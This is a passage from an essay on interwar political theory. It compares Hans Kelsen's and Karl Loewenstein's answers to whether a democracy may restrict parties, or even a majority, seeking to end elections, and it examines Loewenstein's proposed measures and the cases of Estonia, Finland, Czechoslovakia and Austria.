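In *Can't We All Just Get Along?* (2026), Müller examines Kelsen's failure to explain why a majority would hold back. Kelsen observed that the right of a majority presupposes a minority, but this is almost true by definition, and a majority could still leave the minority powerless. He also observed that majorities form through compromise. Müller finds this plausible, since a party has to satisfy several groups to win. Once it has won, though, it owes nothing to the groups outside the majority. Müller also wonders why Kelsen chose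 majority rule if compromise matters so much, since a supermajority requirement would encourage more of it.

Müller finds a better argument in the work of the political theorist Christian Rostbøll, who asks majorities to treat the minority as co-rulers. A compromise gives the minority some influence over the law it has to obey, so its members are a little less subject to the will of others. This fits Kelsen's starting point, which is individual freedom. The argument gives a decent majority a reason to make concessions, but it does not show that an ordinary majority will make them. Müller also warns that the two sides may agree on a compromise that harms people who have no seats in parliament.

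Even in the interwar years, the jurist Hermann Heller was less optimistic than Kelsen and thought that relations between majority and minority could become violent. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Baume quotes, calls the question of what makes majorities restrain themselves "the fundamental problem for any understanding of democracy".

One possible defence is that a majority that expects to lose some day will treat the minority as it would like its successors to treat it. This gives the 55 no reason to be careful, because they plan never to face another election. There is also little to bargain over. They might accept elections every ten years instead of every four, but a party that wants no elections would probably see this as a step towards abolishing them.

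Kelsen may also have hoped that taking part in elections and parliaments would change hostile parties. *The Essence and Value of Political Parties* (2026), another chapter in the same volume, attributes this hope to him. In 1955 Kelsen discussed Catholics and Marxists, the two groups most reluctant to accept that every electoral victory is only temporary, and argued that anyone who excludes dangerous parties in advance assumes that people's beliefs never change. The chapter's example of success is the Italian Communist Party, which moved from revolution to parliamentary politics after the Second World War. Baume, however, does not think that Kelsen expected parliament to educate extremists. If Kelsen did hope for this, it did not happen in Germany, where the Nazis sat in the Reichstag throughout their rise without becoming more moderate.

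### The minority's chance

In 1948 Kelsen wrote that the minority "must have full opportunity of becoming the majority". If 55 voters abolish elections against the votes of 45, the 45 lose this opportunity, and so does anyone among the 55 who later joins them. But Kelsen also wrote that a democracy must not assert itself against the will of its majority. It is hard to see how a democracy could obey both rules in such a vote.

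Vinx's account of Kelsen gives an outvoted minority a ground for resistance. He asks why a citizen who has lost a vote should obey the result. That the law suits more people than it frustrates is not reason enough, since her freedom counts for as much as theirs. She has a better reason if she could argue her case freely and may still win a later vote. Vinx requires a real prospect that power will change hands, not just the legal possibility. He notes that Kelsen himself thought "majority-minority rule" a better name than majority rule. On this reading, majorities can demand obedience only while others are able to replace them. A constitutional court that stops a majority from entrenching itself therefore protects the reason for obeying majorities, and abolishing elections is the most extreme form of entrenchment.

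Other scholars have drawn limits on the majority from Kelsen's work. Spadaro (2022) describes him as an involuntary liberal who implicitly favoured constitutional democracy. Hong (2017) goes further and uses Kelsen's theory to argue that a democracy can suppress anti-democratic expression and still preserve freedom of speech. This argument contradicts what Kelsen wrote in 1953 about peaceful opinions, though his theory may allow it.

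One can also read Kelsen as giving the 45 no grounds for resisting. On this reading, the minority's opportunity is part of what makes a state democratic. If the majority removes it, the state is no longer a democracy, but that gives no one the right to stop the majority, since Kelsen did not allow an "ought" to follow from a fact. He wanted the minority to have its chance because it might be right, but a relativist cannot rule out that the people who want to end elections are right too.

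His advice in 1932 not to resist the majority supports this bleaker reading. Taken literally, though, it would also rule out the constitutional court on which he had served, because a court that annuls a statute overrules the majority that passed it. It seems more likely that he was rejecting dictatorship as a means of saving democracy, and that he still accepted whatever resistance the constitution provides. In that case, a court may stop the 55 if an amendment needs 67 votes. If they gain the other twelve votes, Kelsen's institutions allow the amendment. Vinx's argument would still apply, because the remaining 33 would lose their chance of becoming the majority just as completely as the 45 would have.

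## What did Loewenstein want democracies to do, and why?

In his two articles of 1937, Loewenstein argued that fascist parties had built their whole method around freedoms such as campaigning, winning seats and speaking in parliament, and that democracies had to disable that method by law. Kelsen would let a party that wants to end elections use these freedoms, as long as it remains peaceful.

1. Fascism is a technique for gaining and holding power, with no real idea behind it.
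2. The technique works by stirring up emotion, and democratic rights protect the people who use it.
3. A democracy cannot reply with emotion of its own, because constitutional government appeals to reason.
4. Laws cannot kill an idea, but they can disable a technique.
5. Democracies should therefore pass such laws, even if they have to restrict basic rights for a time.

Step 4 is useful only if step 1 is true. If fascism is an idea after all, by Loewenstein's own account laws can at most slow it down.

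### Is fascism only a technique?

Loewenstein reached step 1 partly by rejecting each of the common explanations of fascism as a general cause. He argued that France and Belgium had alarming fascist movements without having thwarted national ambitions or being inexperienced in self-government. Acute misery was not a general cause either, since he saw little of it in Belgium. He agreed that capitalists had used fascism as a defence against socialism in Germany, Italy, Austria and Spain, but he thought they must have learned by 1937 how much better they did under democracy.

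Loewenstein saw two possibilities. Fascism might be a great spiritual movement, as liberalism had been when it overcame absolute monarchy, in which case resisting it would be a waste of time. Or it might be a political technique, which a democracy could fight. He thought the evidence clearly favoured the second view. Mussolini's followers had marched on Rome before they had a programme, and Franco was trying to conquer Spain without one. Fascists were vague about what they would put in place of parliament, and became specific only when they attacked somebody.

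The weakest part of Loewenstein's argument is his claim that fascism was a technique and not a set of beliefs. Fascism may have had different causes in different countries, and a movement can have both beliefs and a technique. Loewenstein himself listed beliefs that fascists across Europe shared, including hatred of socialism, extreme nationalism, the leadership principle and, almost everywhere, antisemitism. Cliteur and Rijpkema question whether his claim holds for Italian fascism, and they note that in 1944 he treated Nazism as a political philosophy. The murder of Europe's Jews would also be hard to explain if antisemitism had been only a way of winning support.

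Much of Loewenstein's argument still holds if we assume only that fascists, whatever they believe, rely on recognisable methods. A state can break up a party's private army without deciding whether the party has an ideology.

### How the technique uses democratic rights

The technique begins with propaganda. Fascists direct existing discontent at visible targets such as Jews, freemasons, bankers and chain stores, and repeat simple, exaggerated claims. They also set sections of the public against each other. Loewenstein says the leaders plan all this rationally, without the masses noticing.

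The party then seeks power by legal means, because it has learned from events in other countries not to begin with a coup. It enters parliament, makes parliament unworkable and discredits democracy with the resulting chaos. Loewenstein called proportional representation the "gravest mistake" of democratic thinking, because it helps such parties win seats easily. Kelsen favoured the same system to protect the opposition.

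Meanwhile the party builds a militia. It starts with bodyguards for the leaders and stewards for meetings, and turns them into a uniformed force with military ranks and, if possible, weapons. The uniforms intimidate peaceful citizens even when nobody gets hurt. They also give members a comradeship that ordinary parties lack. When members clash with the police, the party can present them as martyrs. Eventually their loyalty to the party outweighs their loyalty to the state, which Loewenstein called "double legality". By the time the party attempts its coup, it has a force that can compete with the army.

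Existing laws were of little use against fascist movements. Most states had laws against secret societies, but fascists sought as much publicity as they could get.

Loewenstein's main example of failure was the Weimar Republic. After the murder of the foreign minister Walther Rathenau in June 1922, parliament passed a law to protect the republic. Bavaria openly defied it, hostile courts weakened it, and parliament renewed it in 1930 in a weak form. A national ban on political uniforms in the spring of 1932 lasted less than two months. Loewenstein also blamed the Treaty of Versailles. Because it limited German arms, hiding weapons looked patriotic, and no government dared to seize them.

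### Why not fight emotion with emotion?

Loewenstein thought it hopeless for a democracy to try to be as stirring as its enemies. The rule of law makes government predictable and protects a private sphere, but people who have long enjoyed these benefits do not get excited about them. "Nowadays, people do not want to die for liberty," he wrote. He thought even the defenders of the Spanish republic were fighting for a new social ideal, or perhaps only for their lives. The depression had also obscured the achievements by which democracy could prove its worth.

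Loewenstein also discussed alliances of democratic parties and thought they would fail unless the state passed laws against the fascist technique as well. One of his own examples raises some doubt about this. In April 1937 Léon Degrelle, the leader of the Belgian fascists, forced a by-election in Brussels to show how popular he had become. The government parties contested it, and Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland defeated him heavily. The result shows that democrats could win an open contest with a fascist, and it is hard to believe they did so without appealing to anyone's emotions. It doesn't show that an alliance is enough by itself, because Belgium had already banned party militias and uniforms in 1934.

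Others wanted to deal with the causes of fascism, especially the economic ones. When the American writer Max Lerner recommended economic remedies in a book, Loewenstein replied in a review, quoted by the political philosopher Mariano Croce in *Democracy*, that "for the moment, politics has precedence over economics". He argued that democracies had to remove the political danger before they could rebuild their societies. In 1937 he had conceded that only removing the causes would end the danger for good, and that no human effort could do this quickly. He therefore expected laws only to contain fascism for a time. He also warned that even the best statutes were worthless without the will to enforce them.

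### Can a state suppress an idea?

Loewenstein took seriously the objection that repression does not work. The conservative monarchies of the Holy Alliance had tried to hold back liberalism after 1815, but it spread across the world anyway. Bismarck's Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats revived when the law lapsed. The tsars banned communism, but communists ruled their former empire by the time he wrote. Loewenstein accepted these examples but replied that they concerned ideas, whereas fascism was a political technique. He saw no historical evidence that a technique was irresistible once people recognised it as one and fought it accordingly.

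This reply fails if fascism is also an idea, though a law can still help protect a democracy without destroying the idea. Bismarck's law did not destroy German socialism, but a law that holds back a movement for twelve years may be enough to get a democracy through a depression. A ban on a militia also stops it from operating, even if every member keeps his convictions.

The harder objection is that a democracy destroys its own basis when it restricts free speech, assembly and the press. Loewenstein answered by comparing the fight against fascism to the First World War, when democracies had suspended constitutional principles and adopted autocratic methods. Few people had seriously objected, and the democracies came through the war better than the autocracies did. He argued that fascism had now declared war on democracy from within, so democracies could again suspend fundamental rights temporarily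 to preserve them. He even accepted "the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

Cliteur and Rijpkema find the comparison with a foreign war unsatisfactory. In such a war the whole democracy faces an outside enemy, whereas a fascist party consists of citizens and may take part lawfully in elections. They see why a state would want to act against such a party, but not how the comparison reconciles that action with democratic principles.

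The comparison with war has two further problems. Wars usually end with an armistice or a surrender, after which a government has to explain why it is still using emergency powers, but no such event marks the end of a struggle against emotional politics. Also, if few people objected to the wartime measures, those measures had broad support. They show that a majority may accept limits on rights during an emergency, not that a government is entitled to impose them on a majority that refuses.

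### The fourteen groups of measures

Loewenstein's second article surveys the laws of eleven European democracies and sorts them into fourteen groups. The table keeps his numbering but arranges the groups by what they restrict. The last column applies Kelsen's distinction between force and the peaceful expression of opinion. Its entries are all inferences, since Kelsen did not comment on these laws.

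| What the law restricts | Loewenstein's group | Would Kelsen's distinction allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Force and its preparation | 1. Rebellion and treason | Yes |
| | 4. Party militias and private military training | Yes |
| | 5. Illegal weapons | Yes |
| | 8. Wrecking opponents' meetings, and provocative marches | Yes for wrecking meetings; doubtful for peaceful marches |
| Organisation | 2. Subversive parties and associations | Only if they prepare to use force |
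| | 3. Party uniforms and symbols | Doubtful for uniforms; no for a badge or a flag |
| | 13. Anti-democratic activity, through a political police and a duty to report it | Yes for armed plots; no for peaceful opposition |
| Speech | 7. Incitement against sections of the population | Yes for incitement to violence; probably no for hatred alone |
| | 9. False rumours, and insults to the state and its leaders | No, apart from calls to armed revolt |
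| | 10. Praise for political criminals | No, unless it incites further violence |
| Public office | 6. Misuse of parliamentary seats, immunity and by-elections | Only against deputies who prepare to use force |
| | 11. Political propaganda in the armed forces | Yes for incitement to mutiny; doubtful otherwise |
| | 12. Party activity by public officials | Doubtful |
| Foreign influence | 14. Foreign agents, newspapers, party branches and symbols | Yes for help to armed groups; no for newspapers |

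Kelsen's distinction clearly allows the measures in groups 1, 4 and 5, which take away much of what made fascist parties dangerous. Loewenstein thought ordinary criminal law was sufficient against open rebellion, as long as the police and army stayed loyal. He put more emphasis on militias and military training, which let a party prepare to seize power while claiming to protect its meetings.

Loewenstein considered a ban on subversive parties the most effective measure. Most laws banning them named no party and avoided defining "subversive". The government decided which groups to ban, and in some countries a court could review its decision. Members were generally guilty by association, even if nobody could prove that they knew the party's aims. Kelsen's distinction might allow the state to dissolve a party that is arming itself, but hardly to punish a member who knew nothing about the weapons.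 Banned parties also came back under new names, as the French Croix de Feu did when it became the French Social Party. Loewenstein thought this much less dangerous if the state had also banned the parties' military activities.

Loewenstein's reasons for banning uniforms show how far he was prepared to go. He wrote that fascists used them to advertise themselves and to intimidate others. Kelsen might accept intimidation as a reason, but every party advertises itself in an election.

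Loewenstein and Kelsen differ most clearly on speech. Loewenstein supported laws against disparaging democratic institutions, although he admitted that the border between slander and fair criticism was "exceedingly dim" and that courts would have to settle what was really a political problem. He cited a French bill under which a person could owe damages for a malicious statement about a public figure even if it was true. Such a law might stop a smear campaign, but it would also threaten a journalist who took obvious pleasure in exposing a corrupt minister. Loewenstein replied to the complaint that these laws violated democracy's own principles by saying that they had worked, which does not answer the complaint even if it is true.

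Some measures concerning public office are easier to defend. Denmark took steps to keep its officials out of party politics altogether, a restriction that treats all opinions alike. The Netherlands restricted its officials' membership only in parties it considered hostile to the constitution. In April 1937 both Dutch chambers approved a constitutional amendment that would allow elected members to be excluded for advocating a change in the form of government by unlawful means. Under Kelsen's distinction, a democracy could exclude such members if they were preparing to use force.

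Loewenstein did not approve of every restriction. He condemned a Swiss bill of December 1936 because it singled out the Communist Party by name and allowed severe punishment of even reasoned criticism of the army. So he recognised that a government could use the language of self-defence to protect itself from ordinary opposition, but he gave no general test for telling when it was doing so.

### What if the majority turns against democracy?

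Loewenstein's articles hardly address the case in which 55 citizens out of 100 want to end voting. In his conclusion he noted that a majority in every democracy he had studied was "still averse to the fascist mentality". He argued that the least one could therefore expect of governments was that they would fight the fascist technique. Because this argument relies on the majority's opposition to fascism, it gives a government no reason to resist once the majority has changed sides, though the word "still" suggests that he thought this could happen.

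Loewenstein knew of at least one majority that disagreed with him about democratic self-defence. In March 1934 Swiss voters rejected a public order bill that he considered moderate on the whole. In 1936 the Swiss government proposed a harsher bill and called it urgent, which would have exempted it from a referendum. Loewenstein remarked that the government was evidently avoiding a popular vote. He thought Switzerland was poorly protected against fascism, but he didn't recommend overruling its voters.

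Other passages point towards resisting a majority. If fascist voters do not know that somebody is manipulating them, their votes are poor evidence of what they want, whether they make up 10 percent of voters or 55 percent. Loewenstein did not draw this conclusion, but he came close when he discussed a recent political crisis in Britain, presumably the abdication of Edward VIII in December 1936. He wrote that the cabinet and the House of Commons had looked for a solution by rational means, and that leaving it to the people would have meant using "emotional methods". He added that general elections are perfectly legitimate. But if a popular vote is emotional even in a stable democracy without a fascist threat, it is hard to say which votes would count as reasoned.

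He also wrote that when "obstruction and sabotage" block ordinary legislation, a democratic state uses emergency powers, which he thought implicit in the notion of government. He did not say how large the obstructing group may be. A minority can obstruct a parliament, but so could the Nazi and Communist majority of 1932. Read literally, the passage lets a government set aside such a majority even if the constitution does not explicitly authorize it. German experience should have made him more cautious, because President Hindenburg's chancellors had governed largely by emergency decree from 1930 until he appointed Hitler.

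At the end of the second article, Loewenstein went further, writing that liberal democracy was suitable only for "the political aristocrats among the nations" and was beginning to lose to "the awakened masses". He wanted to replace its outdated forms with a "disciplined" democracy, or even an "authoritarian" one, and told his readers not to shy away from the word.

His examples make the phrase somewhat less alarming. They include Britain and Belgium, where parliaments and competitive elections continued, and Czechoslovakia, where the cabinet governed increasingly by decree but parliament kept ultimate control. He seems to have meant a stronger executive within a democracy. But he also included Estonia, whose president then had almost unlimited powers, because he expected constitutional government to return there.

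Loewenstein added the condition that whoever controls the emotions of the masses must be "ultimately and irrevocably responsible to the people". If this responsibility is irrevocable, a majority cannot release its rulers from it, and so the 55 cannot abolish elections. He did not say this explicitly, but his condition gives a better reason to resist them than anything he wrote about emotion. The rulers would refuse one decision of the majority but would still face all the voters, including the 55, at the next election.

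He then redefined democracy, at least for a transitional period, as "the application of disciplined authority, by liberal-minded men" in the service of human dignity and freedom. Unlike Kelsen's definition, this one specifies the aims of democracy and the people who are to pursue them, and it doesn't mention voting or majorities. By this definition, a state that resists its majority for the sake of freedom can still be a democracy.

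Croce reads the definition as resting on distrust of the masses and on the belief that power should stay with a politically educated elite. Even if such an elite can be trusted, there is still the question of who selects it. The transition is meant to last until society has adjusted better to the technological age, but Loewenstein did not say who would decide when that had happened, and the rulers might well conclude that the public was not ready yet.

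### A majority that keeps to the law

Loewenstein's other writings make it less certain that he would have resisted a majority that acted lawfully. According to Croce, he accepted in his 1931 thesis that the German parliament could change the constitution in any way, or even abolish it, provided that it did so openly and with the required qualified majority. He objected to the practice of changing the constitution indirectly through ordinary statutes.

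Baume, by contrast, notes in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* that in 1932 Carl Schmitt, a constitutional lawyer who later supported the Nazi regime, counted Loewenstein among the jurists who believed that constitutional amendment must have some limit. She thinks Schmitt was right to do so. Croce's account is more convincing on this point because it describes the thesis's argument in detail. Schmitt may have been thinking of Loewenstein's attempt to limit indirect amendments.

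Loewenstein wrote something similar in 1938, which suggests that he had not changed his mind after 1933. He opened a longer study of anti-extremist laws with a definition of "subversive" activities, which Cliteur and Rijpkema quote. The definition covers people who want to overthrow the political order and who admit or imply that they may use violence, but not a movement that seeks to convert the majority "solely" through lawful propaganda and the ballot. Loewenstein did not object to this exception, though he may have been describing the scope of the laws rather than his own wishes.

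This can be consistent with the 1937 articles because Loewenstein regarded fascists' obedience to the law as a pretence. *A Democracy Capable of Defending Itself* (Chaguaceda, 2026) quotes an undated draft from the Amherst archives in which he described fascism as a creed that condemns violence only until "the time is ripe". The exception would therefore not apply to a fascist party, however carefully it obeyed the law.

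Someone has to distinguish a party that sincerely accepts democracy from one that only pretends to. A militia is good evidence of pretence, and when a party has one, Kelsen and Loewenstein would often support the same measures. Without a militia, the state has to guess what the party would do after winning, and it has a strong incentive to assume the worst about its opponents.

Chaguaceda, who is sympathetic to Loewenstein, attributes to him the view that nobody has a democratic right to organise the end of democracy. The drafts Chaguaceda quotes do not quite establish this. In one of them, Loewenstein wrote that anyone unwilling to "observe the rules of the game" should leave the field, but the 55 do observe the rules and use them to end democracy. A complaint in Loewenstein's first article of 1937 fits the 55 much better. He wrote there that democracies failed to exclude parties that "deny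 the very existence" of the rules, even when those parties outwardly obeyed the law.

Together, these passages commit Loewenstein fairly strongly to resisting a majority that a fascist party has assembled through intimidation and manipulation. They do not settle what he would do about 55 citizens who had heard both sides, felt no threat and still voted to end elections. His account of fascism as a technique gives no reason to stop them, since nobody has used the technique. His condition that rulers remain irrevocably responsible to the people would be a reason, but he never applied it to such a case.

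### Four cases compared

A majority may also turn to force. If the constitution requires 67 votes out of 100 to abolish elections, 55 citizens who cannot win over another twelve might march on parliament. Neither man discussed this case directly. Kelsen allowed a democracy to use force against force, and this rule does not depend on the number of attackers, but he also held that a democracy cannot last against the will of its majority. In the table, "inferred" marks an answer that a man did not give himself but that follows from his other statements.

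| Who wants to end democracy, and how | Kelsen | Loewenstein |
|---|---|---|
| A minority, by force | The government may use force and take steps to prevent the attempt. | The government should suppress the attempt and ban party militias in advance. |
| A minority, by lawful means | Tolerate it and give it the same chance to grow as any other movement. | Restrict a fascist party, because its lawfulness is a pretence. Leave alone a party that sincerely relies on persuasion and the ballot (inferred from the 1938 definition). |
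| A majority, by force | Stop the violence, but do not use dictatorship to keep the majority from power (inferred). | Resist (inferred). |
| A majority, by lawful means | Give way. A court may still enforce a qualified majority if the constitution requires one (inferred). | Resist if the fascist technique produced the majority (inferred). If free persuasion produced it, his answer is unclear: the texts of 1931 and 1938 favour giving way, and the "irrevocably responsible" condition favours resisting (inferred). |

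## What happened where democracies restricted their opponents, and who chose the targets?

By 1937 Loewenstein thought militant democracy had already proved itself, and he used Finland, Estonia, Austria and Czechoslovakia to show what it could do. Austria was a warning, because its government had gone from suppressing extremists to suppressing loyal democrats. He counted the other three as successes. Estonia bears most directly on the question of the 55, since it was the only one of the four where the restricted movement had just won a national vote.

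### Estonia

Estonia's 1920 constitution gave parliament almost complete control and provided for no head of state. When the depression came, many voters blamed the parties. The Veterans' League, an association of former soldiers from the war of independence, began campaigning against corruption, Marxism and weak government. It proposed a constitutional amendment to create a powerful president and halve the number of deputies. The League used a citizens' petition to force a referendum on the amendment (Kasekamp 1996, *The Politics of Popular Initiative*).

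The elected government responded much as Loewenstein would later recommend. On 11 August 1933 the head of government, Jaan Tõnisson, declared a state of emergency, banned the League and the uniformed groups of other parties, and introduced censorship. The League carried on almost unhindered, and the larger newspapers protested by refusing to report on the government for a week. On 4 October, ten days before the vote, parliament raised the quorum for constitutional amendments to half of all registered voters.

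The amendment passed by 416,879 votes to 156,891, or 72.7 per cent. According to Kenkmann's *No Sensational Disclosures*, 56 per cent of all eligible citizens voted yes, so it would have passed even if every abstention had counted as a no. Kasekamp thinks the ban helped the League by making it look like an innocent victim. He also thinks the result can be read as a vote of no confidence in an unpopular government, which had devalued the currency and sold the country's only two warships to Peru.

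The amendment Estonians voted for kept elections. They would elect both the president and parliament, with the first elections due within 100 days after it took effect. A voter could want a strong president, or just want to punish Tõnisson, and still expect to vote again.

The League nominated a retired general, Andres Larka, for president. His three opponents were Konstantin Päts of the Farmers' Party, who headed the caretaker government; Johan Laidoner, who had commanded the army in the war of independence; and August Rei, who led the Socialists. Each candidate needed 10,000 signatures, and the League turned collecting them into a popularity contest. In the table, the count of 11 March comes from Kenkmann and the final count from Kasekamp.

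| Candidate | Signatures by 11 March 1934 | Final count | Part in the events of 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larka | 52,436 | 64,658 | His movement lost its legal existence |
| Laidoner | 18,220 | 38,493 | Became commander-in-chief and closed the League |
| Päts | 8,969 | 18,577 | Declared the state of emergency |
| Rei | 2,786 | 5,071 | Urged Päts to act |

On 11 March Larka had 64 per cent of all the signatures. Kasekamp is less sure than many later accounts that he was about to win. Signatures were easier to collect in the cities, where the League was strong, than in the countryside, where most Estonians lived. Larka also needed an absolute majority to win in the first round, and in a second round the other candidates' supporters would probably have united behind Laidoner.

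The election never took place. On 12 March Päts declared a state of emergency and put Laidoner in command of the armed forces. Cadets from the military academy surrounded the League's headquarters, and over the following weeks the police detained at least 886 people. Parliament unanimously approved the state of emergency. Päts then postponed both elections, and his government removed 916 of the League's representatives from local councils without replacing them.

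Two of Larka's rivals had used the army and the police to remove him from the race, and the third had encouraged them. The parties in parliament also had an interest in the outcome. Kasekamp notes that several of them had lost voters to the League or feared they would.

### Was there a plot?

Loewenstein wrote that the League had prepared to overthrow the government by force in March 1934, and that Päts stopped it. Päts had told parliament much the same. Historians who have looked for this plot have not found it.

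Kasekamp gives several reasons to think Päts did not act on news of a coup. Päts's minister of justice and the interior later said that they had already planned the operation for that night and merely began it half a day early. Päts's appointment diary for 12 March lists the officers who carried it out. The government did not guard the communications sites that plotters would have wanted to seize. The League's leaders had learned that arrests were coming, and on 8 March they told their branches to obey the law scrupulously and stay calm. The League also expected to win an election in six weeks, so it had little reason to risk a coup.

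The state's prosecutors did not prove a plot either. In June 1935, Kenkmann reports, a court convicted 37 Veterans only of organising a political fight so bitter that it endangered public security, and gave them short suspended sentences. Smirnov (2026) examined the criminal files and found mostly harmless political propaganda and no clear proof that the League was fascist. The evidence may be incomplete, because League officials in Tallinn burned papers in the days before the arrests. But diplomats from the six countries that Kenkmann studied also did not believe in the plot at the time. They thought the government had acted because it feared losing the elections.

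A reviewer on eesti.ca objects that Kasekamp presumes to know what Päts was thinking and that much of his case is conjecture. The objection is reasonable when applied to Päts's motives, since he may have sincerely believed that he was saving the country. But it does little to support the claim that there was a plot, because the evidence against that claim comes from orders, diaries and troop movements.

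Kasekamp leaves open whether the League would have given up power after losing a later election. Its members had broken up Socialist meetings, and some of its agitators had threatened army officers with demotion. After the referendum, its newspaper declared that the movement would win or die and would not compromise. Democrats had good reason to worry, though the evidence would also fit a rowdy party that went on to govern badly and be voted out.

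### What did the coup preserve?

Päts recalled parliament in September 1934 but sent it home within days, after deputies criticised him for postponing the elections again. In March 1935 the government abolished all political parties and founded a Fatherland League to support itself. The government also set up a propaganda office, replaced the leadership of the trade unions and took over Tõnisson's newspaper. Four former heads of government who asked Päts to relax martial law had to publish their appeal in Finland.

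Päts said the people were suffering from a political illness, and that "Every step which we have taken has been like that of a doctor." His 1938 constitution abolished the citizens' right to initiate a referendum, which the League had used to win in 1933. It also allowed only three official bodies to nominate presidential candidates. The regime was mild by the standards of the 1930s. It released 73 Veterans and 106 Communists in a 1938 amnesty, and Kasekamp thinks it had fairly broad support. But Estonia held no free national election between the coup and the loss of its independence in 1940.

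Loewenstein nevertheless cited Estonia as an example of "the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods". He knew that only the government's party remained, but he excused this as a transition. He also pointed to a plebiscite of February 1936, which he called honest, in favour of restoring democracy. Kasekamp reports that the regime allowed nobody to campaign against its proposal. When it held elections for a constituent assembly that December, most of the opposition boycotted them, and only 30 of the 80 districts had a contest.

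Loewenstein also wrote that Päts had used exactly the powers that the League's own amendment created. But the amendment did not allow Päts to postpone the elections or appoint a commander-in-chief in peacetime. The League's underground successors did plan an armed coup in December 1935, with help from the Finnish radical right, and the police arrested them before it began. The plot came 21 months after the government had closed the legal route to power.

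Estonia's experience supports Kelsen's 1932 warning against using dictatorship to save democracy. But Päts went far beyond banning a party, so the case doesn't show that every restriction leads to dictatorship.

### Finland, Czechoslovakia and Austria

Loewenstein was an advocate writing soon after the events, so his verdicts on the other three countries need more caution than his descriptions of their laws.

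Finland restricted its communists first. A court had declared their party illegal in 1925, but it re-formed and won many seats in 1929. The Lapua movement, a nationalist and partly fascist organisation, then put what Loewenstein called "decidedly extra-constitutional pressure" on Finnish politics. Under that pressure, the non-socialist parties passed laws that barred subversive parties from parliament and local councils and restricted freedom of speech, press and association. The Social Democrats opposed these laws. The Lapua movement, which used intimidation, therefore had a large part in choosing the target.

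The government later used the same laws against the Lapua movement. When its supporters took up arms at Mäntsälä in early 1932, President Svinhufvud used his extraordinary powers, and the uprising collapsed. Parliament banned party militias in 1933 and political uniforms in 1934. A fascist party continued to stand in elections, but Loewenstein thought it had become unimportant without its military trappings.

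Finland remained a democracy and is Loewenstein's best example, but it also fits Kelsen's views fairly well. The measures of 1932 to 1934 dealt with an armed rising and the means of preparing another, and they left fascists free to seek votes. Kelsen's principle would have allowed a ban on the communists only if they were preparing to use force, and it would have required the government to resist the Lapua movement's lawlessness in 1930 instead of giving in to it.

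Loewenstein considered Czechoslovakia's anti-fascist legislation the most intelligent in Europe. A law of October 1933 allowed the government to dissolve any party that it thought likely to endanger the republic or its democratic form. The party's members lost their seats, could not stand again, and could not re-form the party under another name. The Supreme Administrative Tribunal made the final ruling on whether a dissolution was lawful.

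The government had banned the Nazi parties of the German-speaking minority shortly before the law passed. Konrad Henlein then organised a new German party, which avoided open defiance and unlawful propaganda. In May 1935 it won almost 70 per cent of the German vote and became the second strongest party in parliament. Loewenstein admitted that even the best legislation could not prevent this, or inspire loyalty in people who rejected the state. But he thought the threat of dissolution had made Henlein's party obey the law and kept it from building a militia.

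The law therefore changed the party's conduct but not its voters' aims. This was of some use while the danger came from inside the country. In 1938 Henlein worked openly with Hitler, and Germany took the Sudetenland with the agreement of Britain, France and Italy. Because Czechoslovak democracy fell to outside pressure, its collapse is little evidence of whether the law of 1933 could have protected it from its own citizens.

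In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss began to govern without parliament in March 1933. That year his government banned the Communists and the Nazis and disabled the Constitutional Court, on which Kelsen had served until 1930. In February 1934 Dollfuss crushed the Social Democrats, whom Loewenstein described as intensely loyal to constitutional government, and turned the country into a one-party state.

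Loewenstein condemned Dollfuss and praised Päts, but the two differed less than he suggested. Both banned extremists, governed without parliament and suppressed the democratic parties. Dollfuss used far more violence, and he attacked democrats directly. But Loewenstein distinguished them mainly because he believed Päts intended to restore constitutional government. A test that depends on a ruler's intentions is of little use to citizens who have to decide at the time whether to support him.

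### Do restrictions save democracies?

In two of Loewenstein's four countries, the government that banned the extremists also ended democracy. This does not show that bans destroy democracies, because countries tend to adopt bans when they are already in trouble. The same problem affects the evidence more favourable to bans.

The best-known modern comparison is *Defending Democracy* (2005) by the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia. He compared Czechoslovakia, Belgium and Finland, where democracy survived a strong extremist challenge, with Italy and Germany, where it did not. He emphasised the choices of party leaders and heads of state. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* also cites his observation that militant democracies have tried to repress extremists in the short term and educate citizens in the long term.

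Capoccia's comparison makes it plausible that determined leaders can hold off an extremist party, but it cannot separate the effect of their laws from that of their determination. Politicians willing to pass a strict law against militias are probably also willing to refuse a coalition with fascists, and either decision might have saved the country. The five countries also differ in too many other ways, including their economies, their neighbours and the loyalty of their armies. Kenkmann cites Dirk Berg-Schlosser's conclusion, from a large international project on the same period, that no general theory explains why some interwar democracies survived and others fell.

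The record also depends on which cases are counted. A study of democracies that survived will naturally find governments that restricted extremists and stayed democratic. The record looks much worse if Estonia and Austria also count as countries that tried militant democracy. Loewenstein counted Päts. One can object that Päts and Dollfuss were dictators and that their actions were never militant democracy, but nobody could have known how Päts's regime would turn out when the police closed the League.

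According to Kenkmann, Capoccia agreed with the political scientist Juan Linz that the alternative to the Estonian coup was another undemocratic system, in which a fascist movement would play an important part. If they were right, Estonian democracy was already lost when Päts destroyed it. Kenkmann complains that foreign scholars who take this view rarely explain what danger the League posed or why they call it fascist. Estonian researchers who have studied the League find that it had little in common with the Italian Fascists or the Nazis.

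### Does exclusion make parties more extreme?

The political theorist Nancy Rosenblum argues that radicals gradually become more moderate when they have to compete in elections under democratic rules. If she is right, banning a radical party may prevent it from becoming moderate enough that no ban is needed.

Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug examined a milder kind of exclusion in "The Party as Pariah" (2007). Other parties refused to work with some of western Europe's anti-immigration parties, and van Spanje and van der Brug studied how this affected the anti-immigration parties' ideological positions. Baume cites their paper among studies that support including extremist parties rather than banning or ostracising them. Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn revisited the question in 2015 and did not find that inclusion had generally made radical right parties more moderate.

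This research is difficult to interpret because parties do not choose their partners at random. They are more likely to shun a party that shows no sign of moderating, so a shunned party may stay extreme for reasons unrelated to how others treat it. The research also concerns parties that remained legal. Refusing to form a coalition with a party restricts nobody's rights, so Kelsen could not object to it. An anti-immigration party may also fully accept elections.

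Between the wars, the Estonian Veterans turned to armed conspiracy after the government banned them. Henlein's party behaved more lawfully under the threat of a ban, but its aims still became more dangerous. Neither case supports a confident prediction about how a ban would affect a party today.

### Who may decide?

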